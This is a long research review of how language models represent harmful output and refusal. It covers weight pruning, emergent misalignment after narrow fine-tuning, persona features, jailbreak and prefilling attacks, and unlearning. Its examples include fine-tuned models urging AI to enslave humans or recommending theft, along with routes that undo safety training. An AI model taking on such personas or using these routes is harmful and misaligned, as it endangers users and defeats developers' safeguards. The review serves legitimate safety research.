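The weights for refusal are also concentrated in fewer layers than those for harmful replies. Deleting refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of each model, had about the same effect as deleting them everywhere. For harmful replies, achieving this took half the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models. The weights for harmful replies are therefore few but widely spread, even if they are described as one mechanism. They are also necessary for harmful replies but not sufficient.

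Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reach a different conclusion about location. They ran six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and replaced one component's activations in the harmful run with those from the harmless run. They then measured how far the model's predictions for the next token moved towards the harmless ones:

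$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = |P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}| - |P^*_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}}|$$

where $P^*(M)$ is the prediction after replacing component $M$. The effect was largest in late layers and came mainly from MLP blocks, with attention contributing little.

This is weak evidence about harmful generation. The measure covers only the next token, which mostly shows how a reply begins, and a safety-trained model will usually begin by refusing. Ganguli and Moraffah also report that replacing all the activations that leave the last layer has a negative effect in all six models. This is hard to explain, because the replacement should reproduce the harmless prediction exactly and so give the largest possible positive effect. They also infer that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but no small block of neurons had a significant effect, which would be equally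 likely if the control were spread over many neurons.

### How safety training changes separability

If safety training creates the shared mechanism, harmful replies should become easier to remove as training proceeds. Orgad and colleagues tested this on versions of OLMo-3-7B from each stage of training. For each version, they looked for the deletion that most reduced harmful replies while costing at most ten percentage points on trivia questions. They tested the chat versions again after deleting the refusal weights:

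| Stage of OLMo-3 training | Fall in harmfulness, prefilling | Fall with refusal weights also deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example replies | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent improvement came from the deletions making the model refuse more readily, and much of it disappeared once the researchers removed refusal. From DPO onwards, the improvement remained after they removed refusal. Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first adds a refusal mechanism and later separates harmful generation from other abilities.

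Ten points is a generous allowance for a model that answers only 43 to 45% of the trivia questions. With a limit of five points, the figures in the last column become 39%, 83% and 73%, so there is still a jump after supervised fine-tuning. But the comparison can't show whether DPO caused the jump or any further preference training would have done the same, and the researchers call for a more controlled study.

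Support from other models is mixed. With a five-point limit, pruning reduced harmful replies by 92% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 48% in its base model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the reduction was 94% in the base model and about the same in the chat version. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusals, since its base model refused or gave warnings in 48% of replies. But OLMo did so in 45% of replies after mid-training and was much less separable, so the frequency of refusals isn't enough to explain the difference. Harmful generation was also easier to separate in larger Qwen chat models. It was inseparable from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant loss of those abilities at 7 billion, and easiest to separate at 14 and 32 billion.

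A model's representations of different kinds of harmful requests can stay distinct even as its harmful output becomes more separable. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for seven categories of harm through 39 versions of the same OLMo model. The directions overlapped but stayed distinct throughout training, with privacy violations furthest from the rest. Their arrangement changed most early in pretraining and only slightly during supervised fine-tuning. Some of it was visible even in the untrained model, which had learned nothing about harm, so the categories' vocabulary must explain part of the arrangement.

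### Spillover and relearning

Judging by standard benchmarks, pruning did little damage to ordinary abilities, but Orgad and colleagues found a clear exception with a set of harmless questions they wrote about personal finance. Llama refused 2% of these questions before pruning and 70% after. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but Qwen2.5-14B began 73% of its replies with an apology and Qwen2.5-32B began 46% that way. Neither had apologised before pruning.

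The researchers think the deleted weights are tied to subjects near those a model refuses, because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those for insider-trading strategies. A question about index funds isn't dangerous, toxic or immoral, and it resembles malware mainly in being close to something developers prohibit. The shared mechanism may therefore correspond more closely to the boundaries of safety training than to harm. The increase in separability during OLMo's safety training is consistent with this.

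After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models again wrote harmful replies, though less useful ones on average. When asked for a tool to generate fake business reviews, the pruned Llama only named the tool and described it in one sentence, while the unpruned model gave a full technical description after the same fine-tuning. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry or programming, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

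It is unclear whether the recovered ability uses the same weights. Fine-tuning could change the deleted weights back from zero, and Orgad had not tried holding them at zero. In the talk, Orgad cited earlier work in which researchers deleted a set of weights again after fine-tuning. The second deletion failed because the model had learned another way to produce the behavior. That work used a different method, but it suggests that a model may no longer need certain weights after further training, even if it depended on them before.

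### Broad subspaces of weights

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety occupies particular directions in a model's weights. If that were true, developers could filter later training to leave those directions unchanged. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

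They started from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, $\Delta_{\text{safety}} = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. For each matrix, they used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of this change. If $U_k$ contains the top $k$ directions, the matrix $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ splits any later update into a part inside their span and a part outside it:

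$$\Delta_{\text{later}} = P_k\,\Delta_{\text{later}} + (I - P_k)\,\Delta_{\text{later}}$$

They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful exchanges. The subspace contained about the same share of the weight update in both cases, and no more than random directions did. A subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the update from harmful exchanges than of the update from maths problems.

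The top directions influenced behaviour somewhat more than random ones, but this was true for both kinds of training. Keeping only the part of an update inside them preserved more of the maths gain after maths training and more of the harm after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning. The differences were small. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the top three-quarters of directions gave a harm score of 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.55 for the two random controls. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one random control scored slightly higher than the top directions.

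A more practical test mixed the two kinds of training, with harmful exchanges making up a fifth of the data. Removing the top directions from the resulting update reduced harm about as much as removing random directions did, but it erased more of the improvement in maths. A filter based on these directions would therefore work less well for these models than one that removed random directions.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B don't fit so well. Keeping only the top quarter of directions from the mixed update gave a harm score of 1.56, compared with about 1.40 for random directions, while maths accuracy was 75% in every case. Harm was also higher with the top half and the top three-quarters, again with almost no difference in maths. In this model, the safety directions seem to carry more of the harmful change than of the useful one. This is only a hint because the scores have no error estimates,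 but this is also the largest Qwen model in the study, where we might expect more separation.

Ponkshe and colleagues next compared the updates directly. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite directions, so their updates should overlap most if safety has its own subspace. Instead, the harmful and maths updates overlapped most. With models that the researchers had trained only for safety, the safety and maths updates overlapped most. The first result may be partly due to the procedure, since the harmful and maths fine-tuning both started from the same finished model.

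They also compared the activation subspaces that hold most of the variation for maths prompts and for two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths, and the researchers conclude that harmful prompts have no region of their own. But two groups can vary in the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful activations have the form $(x, y, 1)$ and harmless ones $(x, y, -1)$, where $x$ and $y$ each have a variance of 100 around zero. The first two coordinates hold 200/201 of the total squared length in each group, so keeping 99% of it gives identical subspaces, even though the third coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the harm directions and probes of earlier experiments, which are designed to detect this kind of small, consistent difference.

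### Whether both findings can hold

The two papers' seemingly contradictory findings may be compatible because they concern very different parts of the weights. One reports a distinct mechanism for harmful output in tens of thousands of individual weights scattered among billions, while the other studies a set of broad directions and reports that safety is inseparable from general learning.

Consider what the broad directions do to the deletion of a single weight. Deleting the weight in row $i$ of a matrix with $M$ rows changes that one entry and nothing else. The share of the change that lies inside the top $k$ directions is

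$$\frac{\|P_k\,\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} = (P_k)_{ii}$$

and the average of this over all rows is $k/M$. A subspace made of a quarter of the directions therefore contains, on average, a quarter of the change from deleting any one weight. It can't single out a particular weight unless the directions happen to concentrate on its row. Harmful generation could depend on 40,000 weights, and tests with broad directions might show no sign of them.

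The changes that affect only a fixed set of individual weights also form a linear subspace. If deleting those weights selectively reduces harmful replies, then at least one subspace of the weights is specifically linked to harmful output. Ponkshe and colleagues' results rule out a useful safety filter among the subspaces they tried, but their claim that no selective removal is possible goes further than the evidence.

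The experiments also have different aims. Orgad and colleagues remove weights that the model already uses to write harmful replies, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues try to stop it from learning to write them during later training. A model can rely on a few weights for this behaviour and still have many ways to relearn it, as the recovery after 30 examples suggests. If so, developers could have some success at removing an ability but very little at preventing the model from relearning it.

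Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. Ponkshe and colleagues only tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, and in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, pruning also separated harmful generation poorly or had significant side effects. Applying both methods to Qwen2.5-14B would be a fairer comparison. Another useful test would be to fine-tune a pruned model on a single category of harm, such as malware, and see whether it starts writing hate speech again. The recovery test can't show whether relearning one kind of harm brings back the others, because its 30 examples came from a general collection of harmful exchanges.

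## Fine-tuning experiments on how safety and misbehaviour spread

Researchers can also look for shared parts by training a model on one kind of harm and testing it on another. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a model recommend theft, something inside the model must connect the two, because the training data contained nothing about theft.

The arithmetic of a single training step shows what this inference can support. A step of size $\eta$ on behaviour A moves the weights against the gradient of A's loss, which changes the loss on behaviour B by about

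$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_A \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_B$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning A also makes B more likely. But the gradients cover every weight that affects the reply, including weights that only affect its wording. The gradients for two harmful behaviours might therefore be similar because both behaviours involve harm, or only because both replies start with "Sure" where the model used to apologise.

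### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

The best-known case of misbehaviour spreading is emergent misalignment, which researchers first reported in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and several later ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

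The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. The researchers selected the questions, so these figures don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

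Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the problem. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the assistant's apparent intent in the training data.

In one of the later experiments, researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The data often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to questions about other subjects. A shared output habit can't easily explain this, because a list of numbers has almost no wording in common with those answers. Format still mattered, as the effect was strongest when the questions required answers in a form similar to the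 training data. Models trained on insecure code were also more misaligned when asked to answer inside a Python template.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same kind of spread from incorrect advice. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and every area produced broad misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. That model received only a score, so it wasn't copying the style of written examples.

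### Whether the model just loses its safety training

Misbehaviour may spread simply because narrow fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training. Giordani (2025) argues for this in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* after comparing three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, the chat version, and the chat version after training on insecure code. In one example, the original chat version gave a low probability to a reply expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the other two gave it similarly high probabilities.

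Giordani also compared the training gradients for the insecure code with those for identical code that users had requested for education. The gradients from the two datasets were often at right angles or opposed, which Giordani takes as a sign that they push the model in conflicting directions. However, Giordani subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them. If this was the mean over both datasets in equal numbers, and their separate averages were $a$ and $b$, the averages after subtraction would be

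$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b - \frac{a+b}{2} = -\frac{a-b}{2}$$

These would be exactly opposite even if $a$ and $b$ were almost the same. The result would then show that the model distinguishes the two datasets, but not that training on them has opposite effects.

Base models provide a more direct test because they have no safety training to lose. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the Qwen coding model. The model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task. Training on insecure code produced many misaligned answers, while training on secure code did not. Some answers were hard to classify, such as an insecure script that also displayed the strange message "join my cult".

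Wang and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before fine-tuning, this version gave a few harmful answers, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but wasn't broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same training. Losing safety training may contribute to emergent misalignment in chat models but can't fully explain it.

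### Persona features

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. For each feature $j$, they measured how much its average strength rose across a set of 44 test prompts $E$:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{p \in E}\left(f_j^{\text{after}}(p) - f_j^{\text{before}}(p)\right)$$

The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, steered the original model with each one, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving the replies coherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on text in which morally dubious characters speak abusively. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

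Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The feature also rose more in every misaligned model in the main comparison than in any aligned one, whether the training data was code or advice. Even when only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was stronger, although the model still passed the tests for misalignment.

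Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, including villains. In their account, fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a villain character, since that is one way to make such advice more likely, and the model also picks up the villain's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of replies misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

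If this is right, the shared part is a type of speaker more than a category of harmful content, and there is more than one such type. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened the features for sarcasm, and training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. Insecure code had the most distinctive pattern, and models trained on it more often mentioned a desire for control.

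The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, so good behaviour evidently spreads between subjects too. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice didn't fully undo the original training.

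### Directions that agree only for similar data

If different kinds of bad training strengthen the same persona, the difference between misaligned and aligned activations should point in a similar direction in each fine-tuned model. Soligo and colleagues reported such a similarity in 2025. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the cosines between their directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Taking the direction found at one layer and removing it at every layer of a model cut its misaligned replies from 17% to 0.25%. All the compared models were fine-tuned from the same chat model, so the similarity could reflect something about that model.

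Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the agreement also depends on the training data. They computed misalignment directions for 32-billion-parameter Qwen and OLMo models after training on different datasets. The "aesthetic" data expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
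|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The direction for dangerous medical advice was closer to the direction for disliking good music, which isn't harmful, than to the direction for the same medical advice in code. A general direction for harm would have produced the opposite pattern. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

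This result doesn't quite contradict the results on persona features. A difference in means adds up everything that changed, so two such directions can be almost at right angles and still share one small, influential feature. But the result does mean that a direction from one misaligned model is not a reliable way to detect or correct misalignment in another.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. They measured the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning:

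$$d(p) = 1 - \cos\left(h(p),\, \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations before fine-tuning predict which prompts will get misaligned answers afterwards. Prompts further from the training data later drew less evil replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is slightly inflated because it uses the best layer for each combination, but many other layers showed the same pattern. For the advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, so they may have drawn worse replies simply because they left more room for a bad answer. Open-endedness wasn't a clear problem for insecure code.

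The results look more like ordinary generalization, in which a lesson carries over most strongly to similar situations, than like a single switch from good to evil, which would affect near and distant prompts alike. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises further doubts. It reports that emergent misalignment is brittle, that internal measurements did not consistently predict its onset, and that some of it may come from superficial features of the data.

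### Attention heads in three fine-tuned models

Different models could still produce similar directions using different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information between tokens. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations towards misalignment.

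Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. There were 368 candidates, so if the lists were random, the expected number of heads on all three would be only

$$368 \times \left(\frac{5}{368}\right)^3 \approx 0.001$$

Random lists are too easy a comparison, though, because some heads may strongly affect the chosen layer whatever the fine-tuning data. Two of the three shared heads were just two layers below it. The effect on behaviour is more informative. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model while it wrote its replies:

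| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned replies | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, the outputs had between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned replies.

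These results support a shared mechanism for three kinds of bad advice, but they come from one small model and nine test prompts. The medical model also wrote all the example replies that Haseeb and Tahir used to find the heads. More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained after the replacement, so the heads are only part of the cause.

### Pruning misalignment before it appears

Orgad and colleagues used the same three kinds of advice to test the effect of deleting weights. They fine-tuned a model on one kind and used its bad answers to choose weights by their usual method. They then deleted those weights from the original model before fine-tuning it. To measure the spread, they counted only misaligned replies that fell outside the subject of the training data.

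The deletions reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and for all three kinds of advice. After training on bad medical advice, for instance, the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B suggested that someone who was fed up with her husband consider stealing from him, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy. In most cases, deleting weights chosen with one kind of advice also reduced the misalignment that another kind caused. Deleting random weights of similar size did not reduce misalignment.

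The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the area they were trained on, and scored about as high for it as the unpruned ones. Pruning therefore mainly affected how far the behaviour spread. In a few cases it also harmed other abilities, and one Qwen model's coding performance dropped significantly.

Deleting the weights behind harmful replies, which had worked across categories of harmful request, reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less. The number of deleted weights doesn't seem to explain this, since in Llama the researchers used the same selection thresholds for harmful replies as for the sports and financial advice. But they chose the harmful-reply weights from answers to requests like those in AdvBench, which look quite different from short pieces of advice, so format could explain some of the gap.

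The shared directions, shared heads and transferable deletions all come from experiments with medical, financial and sports advice. Using a single format limits these findings, because Li and colleagues found that the directions no longer align when the format changes. A much harder test would be to delete weights chosen with bad medical advice and then train the model on insecure code. For now, the toxic persona feature is the best evidence of something shared between code and advice.

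### Complying with a bad request and behaving badly unprompted

Betley and colleagues' comparison with jailbreak training gives another reason to separate emergent misalignment from harmful compliance. Their insecure-code models became broadly misaligned but still usually refused explicitly harmful requests. Models they fine-tuned to accept harmful requests complied without becoming broadly misaligned.

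If both problems came from a single weakened concept of harm, each kind of training should have produced both. The difference may lie in whether the harmful intent comes from the user or the assistant. A model that explains to a burglar how to pick a lock is complying with a bad user, while a model that recommends burglary to someone short of money is acting as the bad character itself. The educational version of the insecure code fits this account, because the assistant is only doing what the user asked.

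Taking on a bad character and complying with harmful requests are somewhat related. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature was also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without rules, and Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthens features for jailbreak personas. Taking on a bad character may be one route to harmful compliance, although a model can also comply without doing so.

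### Whether safety training spreads in the same way

Developers would most like to know whether training a model to refuse some kinds of harmful requests also makes it refuse other kinds. The clearest experiment would leave one category, such as weapons, out of safety training and then measure how often the model refuses harmful requests about weapons. The experiment would need to start from a base model that rarely refuses, because most chat models' safety training has already covered every major category.

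*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against harmful fine-tuning that mixes the harmful training data with repeated practice on just eight safety prompts. For these prompts, the method kept the model's first-word probabilities close to those of the original and trained it on complete refusals. Compared with fine-tuning without the defence, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded by an average of 72 percentage points. The models refused only 2.7% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse everything that sounds alarming. Eight prompts can't cover the hundreds of requests in the tests, so refusal practice does spread to other requests. But the practice preserved refusals that the models had already learned, which may be much easier than teaching them to refuse a new category.

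Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two things that safety training can teach. Refusal training rewards a model for turning down bad requests. OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, scores the reply itself:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ is how well it keeps to the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal that offers a safe alternative can still earn a good score.

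The new method was meant to close a gap left by refusal training. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a reworded version that sounded more sinister, though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases. The model's refusal depended on the wording of the request, much as the results of harm probes often do.

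Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completion and the other refusal. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on openly malicious ones. When it broke the rules, its replies tended to be less harmful. On malicious requests, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version refused.

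Safety improved or held steady in most combinations of category and intent, with the largest gains for illicit requests of unclear intent and for malicious requests involving hate. It declined slightly for malicious requests about illicit acts. These results can't show whether safety spreads between categories, because both versions trained on all of them, with separate written rules for each. Training both versions without the hate category and then testing them on it would show which kind of training generalizes better.

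### Testing the shared-refusal conjecture

Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes refusal, which is shared across categories of harm, rather than harmfulness, which is more specific to each category. If they are right, training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request should reduce its refusals across all categories, but its internal signals of harm should remain.

Tian and colleagues' experiments on undefended models partly support both predictions. In each run, they fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 300 harmful examples, which were either coding requests or requests on general subjects. The general examples weakened refusals more, even for malicious coding requests, 92 to 98% of which then succeeded. This is what we'd expect if fine-tuning removes a shared tendency to refuse. But a general collection may contain some hacking requests, so this isn't a clean test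 of whether the effect spreads from one category to another.

Tian and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful from harmless cybersecurity requests in three models, before and after harmful fine-tuning. The AUC stayed above 0.97 in the late layers, even though the fine-tuned models complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in a standard test. Zhao and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning barely changed their harm reading. However, Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the new probes could have relied on other differences between the prompts even if the original harm signal had changed or vanished. They also looked at only one category, so their results can't show whether harmfulness is more specific than refusal.

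Another of their results is harder to explain this way. After fine-tuning on harmful code, the Qwen model often still gave a high probability to opening with a refusal, yet it went on to write harmful content for 22 of the 32 requests where this probability was above 90%. Fine-tuning had therefore damaged something beyond the initial decision to refuse, which is where Zhao and colleagues measure the shared refusal signal. Some of Park and colleagues' category residuals cause refusals themselves, so refusal isn't entirely separate from category-specific harm.

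Zhao and colleagues also applied their conjecture to emergent misalignment, but it fits the evidence poorly. Models fine-tuned on insecure code become broadly misaligned while still refusing most harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice also caused broad misalignment in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse.

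## Unlearning experiments on how far forgetting spreads

Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent before unlearning but doesn't afterwards. Unlearning may have removed the knowledge of chemistry, left that knowledge in place but removed the ability to write it up as a harmful answer, or only made the model more likely to refuse. Developers usually use unlearning to remove the knowledge itself, but they can't tell from the missing answer alone whether they succeeded.

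Testing a model in several ways can partly show whether it is refusing to answer, can't use what it knows, or no longer has the knowledge. Jailbreaks and prefilled replies get past many refusals, so if they fail too, the model is probably doing more than refusing. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge without requiring the model to write anything harmful. Fine-tuning on a little data can bring out knowledge that the model still had but couldn't use.

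### Forgetting a hundred harmful answers

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear case of forgetting that spreads to other harmful requests, which they call the ripple effect. They randomly split 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, an uncensored model wrote a harmful answer and GPT-4o wrote a refusal. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's general abilities, but no jailbreaks.

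Ordinary refusal training only makes the refusals more likely. The unlearning methods also act on the harmful answers. One of them, Safe Unlearning, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the current model's probability of giving the harmful answer divided by the original model's, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the term responds to that ratio. The first term shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely than it originally was. The other two reward refusals and ordinary helpful replies. Another method, Circuit Breaker, pushes the activations on harmful answers to right angles with their original values.

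The table shows how often three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded with the unseen requests, and how often the model refused safe prompts from XSTest. The manual jailbreaks are ten handwritten templates, such as role-play.

| Training | Manual jailbreaks | GCG | Prefilling | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67.8% | 73% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 54.3% | 68% | 88% | 4.4% |
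| DPO, mild setting | 24.1% | 34% | 12% | 8.8% |
| DPO, strong setting | 0.2% | 2% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 0% | 29.6% |

The forgetting spread almost completely to unseen requests. After Safe Unlearning, manual jailbreaks succeeded on 0.1% of attempts with the training requests and 0.8% with the unseen ones. Prefilling also failed, so the model probably lost more than its tendency to answer. The two DPO settings used the same data, but the strong one, which made harmful answers far less likely, was much more effective. So suppressing harmful answers seems to matter more than training the model to refuse.

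Safe Unlearning made Llama refuse nearly 30% of the safe prompts, but broad forgetting doesn't have to cause this many refusals. Circuit Breaker stopped almost as many attacks with hardly any extra refusals, although the model often produced nonsense when attacked. In Mistral-7B, Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of manual jailbreaks from 74.2% to 1.7%, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from 2.8% to 7.2%.

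The main experiment in "From Theft to Bomb-Making" doesn't test whether forgetting spreads from theft to bombs. Requests were split randomly between training and testing, so similar crimes could appear in both sets. The training requests included illegally buying a handgun and contaminating a city's water with cholera, and the test requests included smuggling a bomb through an airport. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments are better evidence of spread between categories, because they used one category to choose which weights to prune and then tested the model on another.

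Zhang and colleagues came closer to such a test with 240 requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark with 16 risk categories. After Safe Unlearning, GCG attacks still succeeded on many requests involving discrimination, hate, child harm, privacy, extremism and sexual content. The researchers suggest that some of these harms, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, are too subtle to depend on particular knowledge, and that others depend on context or policy.

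The training examples may also offer a simpler explanation. Most of the published ones are requests for help with crimes, and Park and colleagues found that hate and adult content carry the most information about harm outside the general harm direction. Forgetting how to help with crimes might therefore spread easily to other crimes but less easily to offensive text. The two studies define their categories differently, so this comparison is only approximate.

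### Harmful content or a familiar format

Zhang and colleagues think the forgetting spreads because the model represents harmful answers similarly. They read the original model's activation at the last token of each answer, leaving out the request, and plotted these activations in two dimensions. Harmful answers formed one cluster and harmless answers another. Training that pushes the model away from a few harmful answers could therefore also affect others with similar representations.

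But harmful answers tend to look alike. Many begin with "Here's a plan" and continue with numbered steps, so the model may have forgotten a format instead of anything about harm. The probabilities of individual words give this alternative some support. In an answer about causing a leak from a high-security laboratory, the probability of the opening word "Here" fell from 0.23 to less than two in a hundred billion. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of "criminal" fell by a much smaller factor, from 0.51 to 0.00004.

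A general loss of the format can't explain the results, though, because the model still used the phrase to start harmless answers. When someone asked about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of "Here" was still 0.93. The extreme drop in the opening word's probability may come from the refusal part of the training, which teaches the model to start with something else. The lower probability of later words and the failure of prefilling are better evidence that the training suppressed harmful content.

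The clusters might still partly reflect the answers' format, subject or style. A single uncensored model wrote all the harmful training answers, and the harmful and harmless answers in the plot responded to different questions. A fairer comparison would have the same model write harmless step-by-step guides on related subjects. For example, a guide to servicing a cash machine could be compared with a guide to robbing its customers.

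The training evidently left ordinary knowledge in place. The researchers asked 100 harmless questions related to the forgotten answers, such as how cash machines protect against fraud and what legal uses a VPN has. Llama gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. The effect that spread was mainly an inability to write harmful answers, and these results can't show whether the specifically harmful facts survived.

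### Removing a dangerous subject

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) was meant to remove knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it along with a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU compares the activations of the model in training, $h_{\text{new}}$, with those of a frozen copy, $h_{\text{old}}$, at one layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\right\|^2$$

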